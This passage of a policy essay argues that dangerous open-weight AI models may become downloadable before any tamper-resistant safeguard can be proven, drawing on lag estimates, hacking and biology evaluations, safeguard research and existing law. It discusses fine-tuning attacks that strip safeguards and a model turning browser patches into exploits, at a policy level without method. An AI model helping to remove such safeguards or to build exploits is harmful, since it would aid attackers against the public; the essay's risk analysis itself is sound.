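2. Dangerous capability has arrived in closed models, or is close.
3. No safeguard yet meets the standard for a safe release.
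4. Proving that one does will take years.
5. Every developer able to build such a model would have to adopt it.

If all five are true, people will be able to download dangerous models well before anyone can show how to make them safe.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.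 Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months. The figure for any one model is rough. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

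The estimated lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models train more on material resembling the public tests, which would make their models look better than they are.

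For hacking, estimates of the gap are closer together. AISI's July estimate, based on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, was four to seven months, and in December AISI found that the gap had broadly held. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, put the gap at 5.7 months. In the same study, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

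All these methods measure the gap starting from a closed model's release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between a capability first existing and anyone being able to download a model that has it is probably longer than measured. That extra time helps only people who know about the private model.

The first premise is sound. The estimates range from about two to ten months, and even ten months would be too short for a safeguard that takes years to prove.

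### Has dangerous capability arrived?

In hacking, the dates from 2026 show how quickly an open-weight equivalent can follow a closed model that its developer considers dangerous. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the July scores.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
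| June | Anthropic introduces Claude Mythos 5 |
| July | British and American government testers give Kimi K3 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models |
| By mid-September | Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3, which writes working exploits about as often as Mythos Preview |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 8 December | AISI reports that K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

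In both cases, the open-weight equivalent arrived about five months after the closed model. The July result also shows that a large gap in scores can offer little reassurance. Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading models, but about four and a half months later AISI reported that Kimi K3's successor had matched Mythos 5 in a different kind of test.

Trends give little extra warning, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Someone planning from the trend would have expected a model like it around November, but by then the weights of a comparable model were already public.

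In early December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the simulated network that K3.1 Pro failed to breach. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, counting from that report, one will be able to do the same between April and July 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects today's best closed capabilities to reach open-weight models in 2027.

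Proud and Fram disagree that open-weight models are already dangerous enough to need such safeguards. They think these models are still below the critical thresholds, and see this as a good reason to test defences now. They do not say what the thresholds are, so nobody can check the claim directly.

For hacking, Proud and Fram's claim is hard to reconcile with what governments and companies have done. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. In June the US government used export controls to order the company to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin. Since November, anyone in any country has been able to download a model that performed about as well in AISI's tests. Proud and Fram could reply that neither model has been shown to break into a well-defended network. Their claim may hold if the threshold is that high, but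 it does not hold if the threshold is the level at which a leading developer decides that a model needs monitoring.

Biology is less certain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that judged models to be "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology too, one should have matched ChatGPT Agent by about March 2026.

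But OpenAI's rating was partly a precaution, and AISI warns that its comparison of open and closed models covers only hacking. The second premise is therefore well supported for hacking and plausible but unproven for biology.

### Does proving a safeguard take years?

The third premise, that no safeguard is good enough yet, has strong support. None of the removal methods Proud and Fram tested met their criteria. Filtering the training data has done best, but nobody has published a test of it at frontier scale. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2025 talk, Stephen Casper said that research on making finished models resist tampering needed "resuscitating", and that filtering had improved resistance about tenfold. Casper, who works on these defences, was still optimistic about finding better ones.

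The claim that proof will take years is much weaker. Progress has been slow. Researchers proposed self-destructing models in 2022, and three years later one of the largest public tests of filtering used models with only 6.9 billion parameters. But few people have worked on the problem, and a small field's past progress is a poor guide to what a large effort could do.

The time needed for one model is also different from the time needed to develop the science. Suppose a developer takes six months to build and check a filter, three to train the model and three to attack it, followed by a six-month trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks. The whole programme takes 18 months. These are invented figures, but they help to show when the work would have to begin. The proof arrives in time if

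s + L + H ≥ D

Here, in months, *D* is the length of the programme, *L* is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, *H* is how long the developer holds back the weights, and *s* is how long the work began before the first dangerous closed model. If *D* is 18, *L* is between 4 and 7, and *H* is 0, the work has to begin 11 to 14 months before the first dangerous closed model appears.

A developer who started such a programme in July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, would finish in January 2027. That is 10 to 14 months after an open-weight equivalent might have appeared.

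So the argument requires only that proof take longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, not necessarily years. That is easily true if developers begin only when they see a dangerous result. The premise fails if they begin early enough or are willing to wait.

### One developer can undo the restraint of the rest

Even a proven safeguard protects the public only if the developers of all the most capable open-weight models use it. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will choose one without it.

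An opinion piece in Transformer gives an example from 2025. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to do more safety testing and ran its worst-case test before publishing the weights. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. They may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check that judgment.

Suppose six developers can build a model at the dangerous level, and each has a 90% chance of adopting a safeguard. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six adopt it is 53%. At 80% each, the chance is 26%. The decisions are probably not independent, because a shared standard or a large customer could persuade several developers at once, and one refusal could give the others an excuse to refuse too.

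Raschka's figures show that a safeguard adopted in only one country would achieve little. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 84 days ahead of the best American one. If American developers alone had adopted a perfect safeguard, the most capable open-weight model would still have lacked it. If Chinese developers alone had adopted it, an American model without it would have matched the best Chinese one about 84 days later, assuming American developers kept the same pace.

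How many developers would agree depends on what they would have to give up. They would give up little by adopting a biology filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but a developer that thoroughly removed hacking skill from its model would probably lose customers to a rival whose model was better at programming.

This premise is slightly too strong. Developers whose models are far behind don't need to take part, and one company's restraint still delays the danger until the next company catches up. But the premise holds for permanent protection, and no technical result can change that.

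### What do the rules require?

A law could solve part of the adoption problem by making every developer meet the same standard. The main existing rules don't do this.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes furthest. It exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how to comply. It calls for safety measures that are robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer will release the model. This comes close to demanding tamper resistance, but the code sets no attack budget or pass mark.

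The training of some leading open-weight models may also have used too little compute for the presumption to apply. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. The European Commission can still designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and newer models may exceed it.

No US federal law requires a developer to test for tampering before publishing weights. A California law signed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the number estimated for Kimi K2.5. A developer could comply by describing its tests honestly, whatever the results.

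China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures mainly cover the services' content and data, so they do little to regulate a model file that people download and run elsewhere.

None of these texts requires evidence that a safeguard would survive a specified amount of tampering. They date from 2023 to 2025, before the jump in hacking ability in 2026. Legislators have kept revising AI law since, so details may have changed.

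### How strong are the replies?

The argument depends mainly on the premises that no safeguard is good enough yet and that some developers would decline to use one. These premises are nearly sufficient for hacking, because the capability is already public. For biology, the outcome also depends on how close the danger is and how soon developers begin work.

A safeguard can be useful without being permanent. If a filter took attackers a year to undo, defenders would have 17 months of warning instead of five. But extra time helps only if defenders use it well, which means getting fixes installed as well as writing them. The Epoch AI list includes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each.

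Another reply is that biology may be easier than hacking to separate from general ability, which is probably the best reason for optimism about the technical premises. But a company that waits for proof that its model is dangerous will have to retrain it, so the reply works only for companies that filter training data as a precaution.

Resistance might also improve as models grow. The trends in small models are encouraging, and a few larger experiments could show within months whether they continue. Even if they do, applying the result to a published frontier-level model would take another training cycle, and models already released would not benefit.

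AI could speed up this research. Agents can write filters, try thousands of fine-tuning settings and look for weaknesses day and night. If they did the filtering and the attacks in the hypothetical 18-month programme four times as fast, the programme would still take about 11 months, because the training run and the laboratory trial would take as long as before. Agents also help people undo safeguards and help companies build more capable models, so the deadline would probably come sooner too.

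*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes a different suggestion from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He suggests that by the time a small laboratory publishes a dangerous model, perhaps in 2028, governments and companies may have closed systems powerful enough to find and stop a terrorist group using it. The essay objects that this would require surveillance of open-model users around the world, which few leaders in AI support and no country could impose alone. It adds that the biological danger is already emerging, while the powerful defensive systems don't exist. A gap of a few months between open and closed models supports the objection, unless progress becomes so fast that a few months make an enormous difference.

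Finally, developers can delay publishing a model's weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and published the weights 12 days later. AISI published its results 46 days after sales began. If Moonshot had waited until seven weeks after sales began to publish the weights, everyone could have seen those results before the release became irreversible. Customers would still have had cheap access in the meantime, because Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

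A longer delay would hurt the developer more. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and after another six months it would have been about eight months behind. Many of the people who wanted to download it would have chosen a newer model. Waiting requires no scientific breakthrough, but a developer that waits alone gives its rivals time to publish first.
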